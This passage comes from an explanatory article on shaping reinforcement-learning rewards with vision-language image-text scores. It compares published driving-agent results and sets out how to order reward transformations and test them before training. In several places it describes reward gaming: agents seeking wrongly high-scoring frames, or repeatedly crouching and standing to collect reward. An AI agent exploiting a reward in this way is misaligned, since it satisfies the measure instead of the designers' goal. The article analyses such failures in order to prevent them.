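| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 | 57% |
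| Chen-SAC | 24.3 | 49% | 0.50 | 16.04 | 50% |

The rewards without a speed term failed again, which makes that result more convincing. The rest of the ranking changed. VLM-RL's success rate fell from 93% to 40%, while Chen-SAC's rose from 8% in the first paper to 50%. Harder traffic could explain VLM-RL's fall but not Chen-SAC's rise, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the implementation or how the researchers counted successes. A rival method's score in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence of how good that method is.

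DriveVLM-RL's main advantage over VLM-RL is that it collided at lower speeds, though it had twice as many collisions. If each of the three trained agents drove the ten routes once, the comparison is based on about six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL.

The researchers also trained agents without a collision penalty and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle. Over all of training, VLM-RL had about 608 such collisions, DriveVLM-RL had 476, and ChatScene, another hand-written reward, had 556. VLM-RL's negative prompt mentions only cars, and its score missed pedestrians. In this test, it was no better at preventing these collisions than ChatScene's reward, which doesn't use the image.

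In four towns that the agents hadn't trained in, ChatScene had an average success rate of 14.3%, ahead of the two image-text methods, VLM-RL (6.8%) and DriveVLM-RL (5.8%), but DriveVLM-RL again collided at the lowest speeds.

All three papers come from researchers promoting their own method, which gives them a reason to tune its reward more carefully than the rival rewards. Two of the papers also share most of their authors. The abstract of *VLM-RL* reports a 10.5% lower collision rate and a 104.6% higher route completion than earlier methods, but these figures match comparisons with different methods. The collision figure matches a comparison with Revolve, which uses a reward written by a language model, and the route completion figure matches one with LORD-Speed.

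### Changing the encoder's training instead

Roy and colleagues varied only the encoder's training loss instead of comparing whole systems. But their two tests, on pairs of frames and on expert runs, depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant or passing them through a logistic curve doesn't change that order, so we can't use the study to choose between these transformations. Subtracting a baseline prompt or projecting could change the order, but the researchers didn't try either.

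The study does show how much a transformation would have to correct. The table shows how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the expert's frames, on a scale from −1 to 1, for three camera positions. The encoder in the last row was trained to score later frames higher than earlier ones.

| Encoder and task | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SigLIP2, pressing a button | −0.73 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
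| Untuned SigLIP2, opening a drawer | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned SigLIP2, opening a door | −0.42 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

With the drawer and the door, moving the camera was enough to change whether the score rose or fell as the expert made progress. No scaling or threshold can correct a score that falls with progress, and reversing the score for one camera would make it wrong for another.

The door results also show why one test isn't enough. With both camera 1 and camera 2, the tuned encoder picked the better of two frames from random and mediocre attempts about 65% of the time. But on the expert's attempts, the scores from camera 1 mostly fell when they should have risen. A designer who had tested only pairs of frames would have seen no difference between the cameras.

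### The order in which to combine them

A designer can combine transformations, as VLM-RL does when it subtracts, clips and rescales. The order matters because some steps discard information that others use. Comparing or projecting should come first, because it uses small differences between cosines to remove irrelevant variation. Scaling comes next, and thresholding or taking differences between frames comes last.

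Thresholding the raw cosine fails on the four humanoid frames because the close-up passes any threshold that the kneeling frame passes. It also removes an incentive to kneel that the raw cosine would have kept. Suppose the robot can kneel close to the camera, and that moving closer again raises both cosines by 0.035. The goal cosine for kneeling there is then 0.305, so a robot standing at the camera would still gain 0.030 by kneeling. After thresholding, the standing robot already has the full reward and gains nothing by kneeling.

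Applying a threshold to both cosines before subtracting them isn't a safe repair, as the table shows.

| Order of steps | Standing | Crouching | Kneeling | Standing, close | Kneeling, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold the goal cosine at 0.265 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold both cosines at 0.265, then subtract | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the cosines, then threshold at 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

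The second order rejects the close-up, but it also rejects a robot that is kneeling near the camera. Both cosines for the kneeling robot pass the threshold, so thresholding discards the difference between them. Only subtracting before thresholding gets all five frames right.

Scaling too early causes a similar problem. Suppose the program rescales the goal and baseline cosines separately to run from 0 to 1 within each episode, then subtracts the baseline from the goal. If the robot kneels without changing its distance from the camera, its baseline cosine might vary only between 0.249 and 0.251. Rescaling would make that tiny variation count as much as the whole change from standing to kneeling. If the program subtracts first, the variation stays small.

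The order of thresholding and taking differences between frames also matters. Thresholding first gives a reward of 1 when the robot starts to kneel and −1 when it stops, so kneeling repeatedly earns nothing extra. If the program takes differences first and rewards every increase larger than a threshold, the robot can collect rewards throughout the episode by repeatedly crouching and standing up.

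The order of some steps doesn't matter. Subtracting the baseline prompt's score and subtracting the previous frame's score give the same result in either order, because both are subtractions. Multiplying by 100 before applying a threshold also changes nothing if the designer multiplies the threshold by 100 too.

### A test to run before training

A designer can compare transformations on labelled frames before training any agent. Once the program has stored the image embeddings, trying another prompt, projection strength or temperature takes a fraction of a second.

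1. **Collect difficult frames.** For the kneeling task, these could show 20 kneeling poses, 20 near misses such as crouching or resting on one knee, and 20 ordinary poses. A simulator can render each from five camera positions, and the lighting should vary too. This gives 300 frames but only 60 independent poses. All five views of a pose should therefore go in the same half of the data, one half for choosing the settings and the other for testing them.
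2. **Plot the scores of goal frames and other frames separately.** The overlap matters more than the distance between the averages, and the highest-scoring wrong frames matter most, because an agent will look for them. The plot also shows the dynamic range.
3. **Measure the ranking.** The simplest measure is how often a goal frame outscores a wrong one. The designer should compute it within each camera position, between positions, and for near misses alone. In the four-frame example, the raw cosine ranks kneeling above two of the three other frames, while the difference between cosines ranks it above all three. If recordings of successful episodes are available, the scores should also rise along them.
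4. **Count false positives at the chosen threshold.** The count that matters is the share of failed episodes with at least one accepted frame, since one is enough to end an episode with full reward.
5. **Train an agent briefly and label its highest-scoring frames.** They should come from many different episodes. If most of them show the goal, training can continue. Otherwise the designer adds the mistakes to the test set, changes the prompts or the transformation, and repeats the test.

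The last step is necessary because the first set contains only the mistakes the designer thought of, while the trained agent has had thousands of episodes to find others. An average over all frames, such as the EPIC distance, can look good even if the agent has found one wrong pose that always scores highly.

Such a test could have caught problems in the driving papers. Frames of a parked car and a moving car in the same place would have had identical scores, showing before training that the image-text score couldn't teach the car to drive. Frames of a car leaving the road would have shown that a prompt was missing.

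Comparing a reward's score distributions for safe and dangerous frames shows how well it separates them. Wasif and colleagues compared DriveMind's scores for simulated frames with its scores for 10,000 frames based on real dashboard-camera footage. The averages were close, at 0.130 and 0.118, and so were the overall distributions, which they take as evidence that the reward carries over to real roads. But they had no labels showing which real frames were dangerous. A score that gave safe and dangerous frames random values from the same distribution would also have passed this check.
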